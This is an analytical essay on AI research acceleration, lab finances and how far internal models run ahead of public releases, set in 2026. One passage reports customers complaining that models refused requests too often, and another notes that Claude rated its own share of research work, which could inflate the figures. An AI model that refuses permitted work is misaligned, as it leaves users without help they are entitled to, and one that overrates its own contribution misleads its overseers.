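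Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A multiple closer to 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. Part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

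That interval covers only the error in each model's score, as Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Other assumptions about how task difficulty varies give values from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

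The estimate also depends on models that the public can't use. Including recent internal models raises it from about 1.7 to 1.9. These models make it harder to believe that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress otherwise continued at its old speed, which Mowshowitz notes one could argue from public models alone.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, but it thinks factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagree about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up.

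METR's result gives a rough multiplier. If overall progress doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the speed to about 1.8 times normal. Setting (m + 1)/2 equal to 1.8 gives a multiplier, m, of 2.6. Cotra starts from the full doubling and estimates that algorithms are improving about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Both results are close to the multiplier of 3 that OpenBrain reaches in January 2027, but METR's range is wide. If the overall speed were 1.3, the multiplier would be at most 1.6, and if it were 3, the multiplier could be as high as 5.

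Anthropic reached this speed while selling Claude models to the public, which is good evidence that a company can get a large research benefit without OpenBrain's level of secrecy. We can't tell from this how much of the benefit came from models that customers couldn't buy.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers would need the estimates to calculate the multiplier directly and the bottleneck details to judge whether it will keep rising.

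Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other labs how to go faster. This is about the most direct public evidence of the research-advantage motive. Anthropic kept competitors from reading how it was speeding up its research, even though it was willing to sell models to their customers.

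The wording of a public report can also affect how large a speed-up appears. Anthropic's public risk report in August described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, the central estimate was just below two, according to Brinsa, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

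Anthropic's safety policy also sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The threshold is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed it. Four days later, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

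### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post from September 2026, instead estimates how much of the work AI does. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* that the company collected about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal records and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude examined how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated each on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy.

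By this measure, Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Claude supplied the ratings, so any tendency to overrate its own part would inflate these figures.

The share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to the multiplier. Anthropic weights tasks by the human time they take, so if the 26% that AI leads took no human time and nothing else had changed, people would finish everything in 74% of the time, a labour speed-up of 1.35. In Cotra's model, that gives a multiplier of only about 1.16. Most of the acceleration METR found would therefore have to come from tasks that people and Claude do together or from experiments that nobody would have tried before, neither of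 which the 26% figure covers.

The amount of code merged is also an imperfect measure of productivity, because new code may be worse or less concise than old code. Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone must have more than doubled each researcher's output if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, but notes that others at METR disagree.

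### Where OpenAI's agents succeed and fail

OpenAI's September post also reports how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August its research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, where an agent-workday is one agent running for eight hours. An agent that spends eight hours on a bad idea counts as much as one that solves the problem in the same time, so the figure can't be converted into a research speed-up. The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI's compute had grown a lot too, which could explain part of the increase.

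OpenAI's November follow-up, also titled *Research acceleration*, reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of delegated tasks without human intervention when the tasks would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, success rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers had changed what they delegated over those months, as The Rundown AI points out, so better choice of tasks may account for some of the improvement.

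The averages also hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs, but failed at 75% of those that involved writing inference code, the software that runs a trained model (Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). OpenAI warned in September that a failure at any stage can hold up the whole research process. As agents take over the easy stages, the difficult ones take up more of people's time and increasingly determine how fast research moves.

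Deciding what to research is one of those difficult stages. OpenAI researchers still criticise agents' judgement and complain about "AI slop". They credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. A model that contributes ideas could raise the multiplier in a way that faster coding cannot, because better ideas waste less experiment compute.

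Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic seem to value AI help very differently. OpenAI surveyed 101 people, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. Taken literally, this means six people with agents are worth ten without them, a labour speed-up of about 1.7 times. Anthropic staff said in informal Slack polls that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster. METR treated those polls as very loose evidence. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety group Redwood Research, had earlier suggested that an outside party interview staff and managers instead.

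Even good interviews would not compare the internal model with the best public one, which is the comparison that matters most for withholding. A company could measure the difference by giving some research teams only the public model for a month and comparing their results with those of teams using the internal one. That difference would be close to what a rival would gain if the company sold the internal model.

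## Can a company afford not to sell its best model?

A company that keeps its best model for research gives up sales. Frontier companies spend tens of billions of dollars a year on computing power, and most of that money comes from customers and investors. The obvious objection to OpenBrain's behaviour in *AI 2027* is that a real company in its position would start to lose both.

Customers who pay by usage can move their work as soon as a rival sells a better model. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay for each token (a small piece of text) that a model processes, and a smaller part comes from subscriptions, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026). PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, was more optimistic, arguing that contracts hold businesses, which it put at 80% of Anthropic's revenue, more firmly than habit holds consumers.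 But a contract priced by the token doesn't guarantee how much the customer will use.

Prices also tend to fall. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, price cuts on new model versions and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. A company that withheld its best model would be selling an ageing model while prices fell.

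Investors pay for growth. Before Anthropic listed its shares, it was reportedly aiming for a valuation of $2 trillion, which Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* put at roughly 31 times its annualized revenue as of July. Few people would pay that for a company whose sales weren't growing. A company that loses money is even less free to withhold its best model. It has to keep raising money, because it can't raise prices much while rivals sell similar models, and it would fall behind if it cut research.

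Investors in a company with heavy losses are already betting on its research, because the losses make sense only if future models will earn far more than present ones. They might accept a delay in sales if they believed it would bring those models sooner.

### The value of ordinary work

A stronger economic objection is that a company reserving its AI workers for research may give up a larger market for a smaller one. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, writing for the research group Epoch AI in 2025, argued that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy rather than from research.

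The chips depend on that larger market. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. The two companies can keep growing this fast for a few years by taking a larger share of the total. If they started at 20% and their compute quadrupled each year while the world's tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five.

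After that, fourfold growth would require the world to more than double its spending on AI chips and data centres every year, from a level already near $1 trillion. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically, and a model that only its maker uses is unlikely to do that.

Years of withholding would therefore be hard to finance. This is much less of a problem for OpenBrain, which starts selling Agent-3-mini only about half a year after Agent-1-mini.

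### Hiring, feedback and iterative deployment

Releasing a model also has benefits that don't appear in a company's accounts. A well-known product attracts researchers, many of whom want people to use what they build. Users find faults that testers miss and give the company examples of real tasks to train on. Selling an older model keeps some of these benefits, but customers can't find the new model's faults without using it. Hiring may matter less once AI can do much of the work of junior staff.

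OpenAI has a policy, which it calls iterative deployment, of releasing increasingly capable models in steps so that it can learn from each one and society has time to adjust. The policy doesn't require OpenAI to sell each model as soon as it works, but it is a reason not to skip a generation. Customers who went from Agent-1-mini to Agent-3-mini would face the kind of sudden jump that the policy is meant to prevent.

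The policy does allow delays for safety. In August 2026, concern about Astra's hacking abilities also led OpenAI to slow the model's release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A delay meant only to get ahead in research would be harder to reconcile with iterative deployment.

### How OpenBrain pays its bills

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps selling cheaper models while using most of its new chips for research. The figures below come from the scenario's supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025). The 2027 column averages the four quarters, and revenue per chip is calculated from the other rows.

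| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average compute (H100e) | 250,000 | 1 million | 4 million | 10.75 million |
| Share serving customers | 33% | 30% | 28% | About 17% |
| Compute serving customers (H100e) | 82,500 | 300,000 | 1.12 million | 1.8 million |
| Annual revenue | $4 billion | $14 billion | $45 billion | $140 billion |
| Revenue per H100e serving customers | $48,000 | $47,000 | $40,000 | $78,000 |
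| Annual compute cost | $6 billion | $16 billion | $40 billion | $100 billion |

By the last quarter of 2027, customers get only 13% of OpenBrain's compute. But the total has grown sixtyfold since 2024, so they still get nearly 24 times as much as they did then. OpenBrain can give its customers a shrinking share without switching anything off, as long as its stock of chips grows this fast.

Research experiments are the main reason customers' share of compute shrinks. The experiments' share rises from 6% in 2026 to 35% in late 2027, while running the AI researchers never takes more than 6%. Dean expects OpenBrain to have plenty of AI labour and too little compute for testing its ideas. If customers had kept their 28% share, they would be using 4.2 million H100e at the end of 2027 instead of just under 2 million.

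Dean calls the shares a best guess rather than an informed forecast. His figures for total compute look accurate so far. He projected that the leading company would average 1 million H100 equivalents in 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million over that year.

The revenue projection for 2027 is harder to believe. Revenue triples while the compute serving customers grows by only about 60%, so revenue per chip has to nearly double from 2026, after falling slightly in the previous two years. Some increase is plausible, because smaller models need fewer chips and Dean expects customers to move from chatbots to AI workers that replace whole jobs. But rivals also get more efficient, and competition tends to pass such savings on to customers. Agent-3-mini is also cheap, so reaching the projected revenue would require a great many users.

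The timing is also demanding, because most of the revenue would have to come in the second half of 2027. Dean expects the leading company's annualized revenue (its current rate of sales extended over a full year) to reach $50 billion by the end of 2026. If that rate averages $70 billion in the first half of 2027, when customers can buy only versions of Agent-1, OpenBrain takes in $35 billion in those six months. It then needs another $105 billion in the second half, an annualized rate of $210 billion.

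Revenue has tripled that fast before, though from a much lower base. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's annualized revenue went from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026. A company selling a model better than its own typical employee might well match that growth. The $140 billion is therefore credible only because OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July. If OpenBrain had sold nothing new all year and its revenue had stayed around $70 billion, it would have fallen at least $30 billion short of its compute bill.

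Some of these figures also differ between the documents behind *AI 2027*. The main text gives OpenBrain $35 billion in revenue for 2026, $10 billion less than Dean's table. At $35 billion, OpenBrain's revenue would not cover its compute costs in 2026 and would have to quadruple the next year. Dean's quarterly estimates of compute spending in 2027 add up to $120 billion rather than $100 billion, which would leave $20 billion instead of $40 billion for salaries and everything else.

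### The companies' accounts in 2026

Anthropic's securities filings now allow a comparison between OpenBrain and a real company. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) gives the figures for the second and third quarters, and the first-quarter figures follow from its half-year totals.

| Anthropic, 2026 | Revenue | Operating result |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | Loss of $1.7 billion |
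| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | Profit of $1.0 billion |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |

Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in nine months. If the fourth quarter only matched the third, its revenue for the year would be about $50 billion, more than Dean projected for the leading company.

Anthropic's annualized revenue was $30 billion at the end of March, although the quarter that had just ended brought in only $4.7 billion. By July the annualized figure was more than $65 billion, according to Weiss Ratings' *Anthropic’s $2 Trillion IPO Faces a Risk Wall Street Missed*. Weiss Ratings also warns that Anthropic seems to count some sales through cloud partners in full, whereas its peers count only their own share, so comparisons can make Anthropic's revenue look larger relative to theirs.

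Anthropic attributed its third-quarter loss mainly to $5.0 billion spent on compute under short-term commitments, which cost much more than multi-year ones, and $2.0 billion in non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, but Nolan explains that most of this was an accounting charge for the rising value of its convertible notes.

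OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times as much as in 2025. In November The Next Web reported that it had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter (*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*). In December Fortune put OpenAI's annualized revenue at about $50 billion, roughly unchanged from two months earlier (*OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating*).

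Anthropic could therefore lose a few billion dollars in sales and still be roughly where it was at the start of the year. OpenAI already spends about two dollars for each one it earns, so investors would have to cover any sales it lost.

### A spring without the best model

Anthropic has tried something close to what the objection rules out. After it withheld Mythos Preview in April 2026, it put no model of that class on general sale until Fable 5 on 9 June. Three days later the federal government ordered the company to suspend its two most powerful models, as *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* recounts. Customers could therefore buy a Mythos-class model for at most three weeks of the second quarter, yet Anthropic's revenue that quarter was 144% higher than in the first.

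Investors didn't object either. In April, when Anthropic was worth around $380 billion, Nolan (2026) thought withholding the model could pay off in the long run (*What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*). By June, Anthropic had raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion.

This is good evidence that a company can grow very fast on its second-best models, at least for a few months. But Anthropic might have grown faster still with Mythos on sale, because demand for coding agents was surging. Anthropic also publicized how strong the model was, which may have impressed investors more than a product launch would have. A company that withheld a model in secret wouldn't get that publicity.

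Growth slowed to 47% in the third quarter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the likely reason was the quality of Anthropic's models relative to its rivals'. Users disliked several versions of Opus, Anthropic's next model line down, and OpenAI's Astra was impressive. Fable also came with requirements to retain customers' data. If he is right, customers cared less about whether Anthropic was selling its best model than about whether a rival was selling a better one.

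### What a six-month delay costs

Suppose a company has $50 billion in annual revenue and a new model that would raise that by 20%, or $10 billion a year. Delaying the model's release by six months would cost the company about $5 billion.

The company loses less in profit than in sales, because serving customers is expensive. If each dollar of sales costs 40 cents to serve, a company that forgoes $5 billion in sales gives up $3 billion in profit and keeps $2 billion worth of computing for its own research. Some of those sales may only be postponed, since a customer who would have started a project in January may start it in July.

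The loss is much larger if the model would open a new market. Withholding a model that would double the company's sales costs it $25 billion over the same six months. Agent-3-mini would open such a market because it can replace many remote workers, so withholding it would be very expensive.

$5 billion is about five weeks of OpenAI's planned compute spending for 2026. In the earlier worked example, withholding a model for six months gained the leader at most 4.5 months on a rival with only a weaker public model, and at most 1.5 months on a rival with a good internal model. At those maximums, each month of lead costs about $1.1 billion in the first case and $3.3 billion in the second. A company that expected an intelligence explosion might consider either price well worth paying.

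The effect on the company's valuation could be much larger than the lost sales. Investors who valued the company at 31 times revenue and thought it had permanently lost $10 billion in annual sales would lower their valuation by about $310 billion. If they instead thought the company had a stronger model to sell later, they might value it more highly than before. A company that withholds a model therefore has a strong financial reason to let investors know about it.

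Releasing a model also has financial risks. After the June order against Anthropic, Fortune (2026) reported that David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, believed such interventions have a chilling effect. Fortune also suggested that OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model. A company that has bought chips to serve a new product can lose billions if the government then takes the product off the market.

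### Ways to pay for withholding

Selling smaller or older models is the most practical way to cover the cost. OpenBrain does this throughout *AI 2027*, and Anthropic did it in the spring of 2026. It works as long as these models are about as good as anything rivals sell. The company can also use the withheld model to find ways to run the public ones on fewer chips.

A company could also sell restricted access at a high price. According to Rijo, Anthropic has about 250 customers that each brought in more than $10 million over twelve months. To make up $5 billion in six months, each would have to pay an extra $20 million. A large trading firm might pay that to have a better model than its competitors, but it is hard to imagine 250 companies agreeing. With each client, more people would also know what the model could do. To avoid that, the company could use the model internally, for example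 to trade or to write software, and sell only the results.

Private capital can fund a long delay in selling a company's best model. According to Nolan, Anthropic had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Its operating expenses that quarter were $17.5 billion. At that rate, it could operate for more than two years without any revenue, not counting the money from its stock listing.

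That calculation is too generous because expenses were growing fast, having risen by almost $7 billion in a single quarter. Anthropic has also signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Rijo says these extend over two decades, which averages about $45 billion a year. Reserves can fund a short period of secret research, but a company needs customers to meet commitments like these.

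Some investors will fund a company with no product. Safe Superintelligence, which plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025, according to press reports. At the rate of Anthropic's operating expenses in the third quarter of 2026, that money would have lasted a little over two weeks. Investors have put far more into companies with fast-growing sales, and private demonstrations of an unreleased model might not persuade them to invest as much in a company with no sales.

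A developer has much less need to sell its best model if its parent company has other income. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and its advertising business brings in money whether or not it sells its newest model. But Google DeepMind shares that compute with other parts of the company. Epoch AI reports that about half of Google's compute for machine learning goes to its cloud business, and guesses that Google DeepMind uses slightly less than half of the total. Google could afford to withhold a model more easily than OpenAI could, though its cloud division would have reason to object.

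Governments could also pay, and they have financed projects on this scale before. They would probably want tight security and a say in how the company used the model. Government money would therefore help a company keep a model from the public, but the company would find it harder to keep the state out. A company withholding a model partly to avoid government control might prefer to borrow.

A company like Anthropic can easily cover a six-month delay with existing sales and reserves. To withhold its best models for several years, a company would need a rich parent company, government funding, or a steady supply of weaker models that customers still wanted to buy.

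### What a stock listing changes

Anthropic listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026, in an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Its new shareholders might demand that it sell whatever models it has.

Shareholders have little power to insist that Anthropic sell its best model. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before offering shares to the public, a company controlled by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust whose members have no financial stake can choose a majority of the directors. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. Shareholders who disliked a delay couldn't outvote the founders,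 but they could sell their shares, and a lower share price would make it harder for Anthropic to raise money and reward its staff.

Commercial pressure affected Anthropic's safeguards even before the listing. In early September, the company was trying to relax some of the safeguards on Mythos and Fable after customers complained about how often the models refused requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). It also introduced a way to monitor business use without storing customers' data. A company under such pressure may find it easier to weaken the conditions on a sale than to give up the sale.

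A stock market listing also makes the cost of withholding a model more visible, because investors can see in the quarterly results when growth slows and ask why. US securities law forbids companies from misleading investors but doesn't generally require them to announce every product they are holding back. Investors might therefore see that sales had suffered without learning what the unsold model could do.

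Anthropic's filings told investors a good deal about its research. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as saying that the company's core business plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The original filing also warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). The amended filing of 2 November added that Anthropic might "imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration.

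Investors also had reason to know that Anthropic might not sell every model it built. In August, three months before the record offering, the company disclosed an internal model, known as Model 2, that was stronger than its public ones, and wrote that it had no current plans to release it. By the time of the offering, Anthropic had put Fable 5.2 on sale, so its products had not fallen far behind.

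### When a rival releases first

The $5 billion estimate leaves out any change in the company's existing sales. If no rival sells a better model, customers who would prefer the new model keep using the old one, and the company loses only the extra 20%.

Suppose instead that a rival releases an equally good model at the start of the six months, and customers who account for 10% of the company's existing sales move to it. The company loses another $2.5 billion over the half-year, for a total of $7.5 billion. If those customers have rebuilt their software around the rival's model and don't come back, the company loses $5 billion in each following year, even after it releases its own model.

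The rival's release also removes most of the benefit of withholding, because the rival now has an equally good model for its own research. In this example, withholding costs the company $5 billion when it has a clear lead, and keeps a rival several months behind. Once the rival has caught up, withholding costs $7.5 billion and gains the company almost nothing.

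## How far ahead of public models have internal ones been?

Companies can hold a model back for several months, but most of the delays since 2025 that outsiders can date have lasted weeks or a few months. The longest well-dated delay was earlier, when OpenAI had GPT-4 for about seven months before the public could use it under that name. All of these models were ones that companies chose to disclose, so the cases can't rule out a stronger model that nobody outside has heard of.

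### Why the gap is hard to measure

OpenAI had GPT-4 for between a little over five months and more than seven before the public did, depending on the dates one picks. It finished training the model in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023. The end of training isn't a clear starting date, because OpenAI kept adjusting the model before release and customers never got the August version. Microsoft's Bing chatbot also ran an early version from February, so some people used GPT-4 before its release without knowing it.

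The gap is harder to measure for newer models because several releases may share a base model. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo write in AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) that GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are probably different continuations of one base model. GPT-4o came out in May 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025. Counting from the base model would give GPT-5 a gap of more than a year, even though OpenAI was selling other versions of the same model for most of that time.

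It is most useful to measure an internal model's lead from the day the company's staff begin real work with it, because it can speed up research from then on. Companies seldom publish that date, but Anthropic did for Claude Mythos Preview, so its lead is one of the few that outsiders can measure properly.

Companies also seldom publish scores for models they haven't announced. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo suggests that each company post a public leaderboard of its best internal results on every measure of interest once it reaches an agreed score on certain benchmarks. Without something like this, outsiders mostly learn about internal models when a company has an achievement to show off, and they learn how the model did in its best subject.

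Finally, the model behind the achievement may not be the one that later goes on sale. In July 2025 a version of Google's Deep Think reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. About two weeks later, Google offered Deep Think to subscribers paying $250 a month. The public version was a variation of the Olympiad model and reached only bronze standard in Google's own tests, according to Engadget's *Google rolls out its most powerful Gemini model yet*. The public therefore waited about two weeks for the Olympiad model only if this variation counts as the same model.

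### The dated cases

The table uses the date of the earliest firm evidence for each model, which is often later than the day staff started using it, so most of the gaps are minimums.

| Model | Earliest dated evidence | General release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Training finished, August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| OpenAI's Olympiad model | Gold-level result, July 2025 | Unclear | Unknown |
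| Google's Olympiad version of Deep Think | Gold-level result, July 2025 | Bronze-level variation, August 2025 | About 2 weeks, for the weaker version |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal use, 24 February 2026 | Fable 5, of the same class, 9 June 2026 | 15 weeks |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI restricts work on it, 7 August 2026 | In outside use by October 2026 | Up to 12 weeks after the restriction |
| Research version of Claude | Result on the Riemann zeta function, 10 August 2026 | Unclear | Unknown |
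| Gemini 4 Carbon | Announcement, 28 October 2026 | 10 November 2026 | At least 13 days |
| Claude, version unclear | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 | Unclear | Unknown |
| Internal research model of Claude | Invariant subspace result, 2 December 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 | Still open |
| Internal version of Gemini 4 | Cohen–Lenstra result, 2 December 2026 | None by 5 December 2026 | Still open |

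When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it also had a model with gold-level skill in Olympiad mathematics that it did not plan to release for months. This is the best-known example of an internal model that was ahead of the company's products. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, by Acharya and Delaney, treats it as part of a trend in which companies keep systems internal that are considerably ahead of anything the public can use.

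In the summer of 2025, OpenAI had an internal model that was better at mathematics than its public ones, as the scenarios assume. But the model's Olympiad result does not show that it was better than GPT-5 at ordinary work, or that OpenAI's researchers used it much. An experimental model can solve harder problems than a released one and still be slow, expensive and awkward to use.

It is unclear whether OpenAI ever sold that particular model, but the public got a similar ability about four months after OpenAI's announcement. In late November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of DeepSeekMath-V2, which reached gold level on the same Olympiad problems.

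### Gemini 4 Carbon

Carbon shows how short the restricted stage can be. Google announced it on 28 October 2026, giving it first to cybersecurity defenders through its Fairwind Program, and planned to add trusted partners gradually. According to TrustList's *Gemini 4 Carbon*, Google was also taking part in the US government's voluntary testing of models before release. Google promised everyone else access "as soon as possible" but gave no date.

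After a 13-day wait, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers on 10 November (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*). Consumers needed a subscription starting at $100 a month and had a daily limit in Google Search (Keverenge, 2026, *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers*). That counts as a general release, although most people who use Google's free products still didn't have Carbon.

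Google had surely used Carbon internally before 28 October, but the date its training began puts a rough limit on how long. FutureSearch's *When will Google ship the flagship version of Gemini 4*, a forecast from before the launch, gives 21 July 2026 as the day Google began pre-training Gemini 4. If that date is right and Carbon came out of that training run, general release came only 16 weeks after training began. Internal use before release must have been shorter than that, since Google had to train the model first.

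FutureSearch's median date for general release of the flagship was 15 June 2027, and it gave a 10% chance of a release before 15 March 2027. Google's most capable model was on sale four months before that date, so the wait was much shorter than FutureSearch expected. Anyone who estimates the release gap from how long companies used to take is likely to overestimate it too.

An internal model can be much more capable than public ones even if it is released soon afterward. Google announced Carbon only two weeks after its predecessor, Argon. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis scored Carbon 59 on its index of model ability, nine points above Argon. Google very likely had a working version of Carbon when it announced Argon. If so, its best internal model was nine points ahead of the one it was announcing, and the public caught up within four weeks.

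### What the mathematical results reveal

In 2026 the clearest signs of strong internal models came from mathematics, where proofs are dated and other people can check them. On 10 August Anthropic announced that "an unreleased research version of Claude" had made progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is that, of the points where a certain function equals zero, all the important ones lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of them do, and Claude raised this figure to 67.2%.

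Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes the work behind the result. A staff member who is not a mathematician asked Claude to attempt the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, all of which failed. When he asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. Two of the copies developed the main ideas, while 30 tried to find new ones and failed. The staff member mostly sent encouragement.

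Claude produced 31 million tokens of output in all, which would cost $310 at Carbon's introductory price of $10 per million output tokens. The true cost was probably higher, because agents also read a lot of text and a research model may be more expensive to run than Carbon. Even so, many customers could afford an attempt on this scale.

This makes it harder to tell how much of the result came from the quality of the internal model and how much from the effort spent on it. The research version may have been much better than any Claude model on sale. Or the public model might have found the same proof if someone outside Anthropic had run 60 copies of it for a day and a half with an equally demanding request. Anthropic could test this by giving both models the same instructions and the same number of tokens on a problem that neither had seen solved.

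OpenAI's results from that period involve a model that customers later received. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reported on 8 September that Astra had resolved or made substantial progress on decades-old problems in fields including group theory, coding theory and lattice cryptography. OpenAI already had Astra on 7 August, when it restricted work on the model. In October the news agency AFP reported that an engineer had used GPT-6 Astra to decode a letter from 1809. Customers therefore waited at most 12 weeks after the restriction, but how long OpenAI had used Astra before August is unknown.

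Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) covered an AI proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis in October. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic who had helped check the August result, released a proof of the full hypothesis that he had produced with Claude. In August, Anthropic had not expected Claude's techniques to lead to a full proof.

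The proof is written in Lean, a programming language for checking mathematics by computer. Landymore (2026) writes in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that it would fill about 60,000 pages, and that the organisations behind Lean and its main mathematics library confirmed the proof the day after it was released.

Landymore credits Claude without naming a version, which leaves open whether the most famous AI result of the year came from a publicly available model. Alpöge may have used Fable 5.2, which Anthropic had put on general sale on 9 November, or a research model that had not yet been released to the public.

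The invariant subspace problem is a clearer case. The problem is whether every operator of a certain kind on an infinite-dimensional space must map some smaller part of the space into itself. On 2 December Anthropic published a counterexample and credited it to an internal Claude research model. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes an independent rebuild of the proof, which passed three separate proof checkers.

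On the same day, Google DeepMind published a proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, a set of predictions in number theory. Radar Digital reported that a team of AI agents, guided by the mathematician Carlo Pagano, had found the proof with an internal version of Gemini 4. Google was already selling three models from the Gemini 4 family. The internal version might be a stronger successor or nearly the same model with better tools and more computing power.

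These cases show that by early December 2026 both companies had internal models that could do research-level mathematics, but not that the public models couldn't. The internal models may have been able to do it earlier, since a company has to check a proof and write it up before publishing it.

### Kokotajlo's guess

In an April 2025 essay, Kokotajlo guessed that companies typically announce a frontier capability to the public about three to nine months after it first exists. That estimate excludes the time between the announcement and the model going on sale, which can be long. He wrote that the essay had been in his drafts for a year, so the guess may partly describe 2024.

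GPT-4 fits his range. In most later cases, the gap before the announcement was shorter. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview six weeks after internal use began, and OpenAI announced its Olympiad result within days of the contest, although the model may have had the ability for longer. The gap before general release fits the range a little better, since Mythos-class models reached the public after 15 weeks.

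This doesn't refute Kokotajlo, because the sample leaves out the cases that would best support him. If a company has kept a model secret since April 2026, nobody can list it yet. Gaps become visible only when they end, so any list made in the middle of a fast-moving year will overrepresent short ones.

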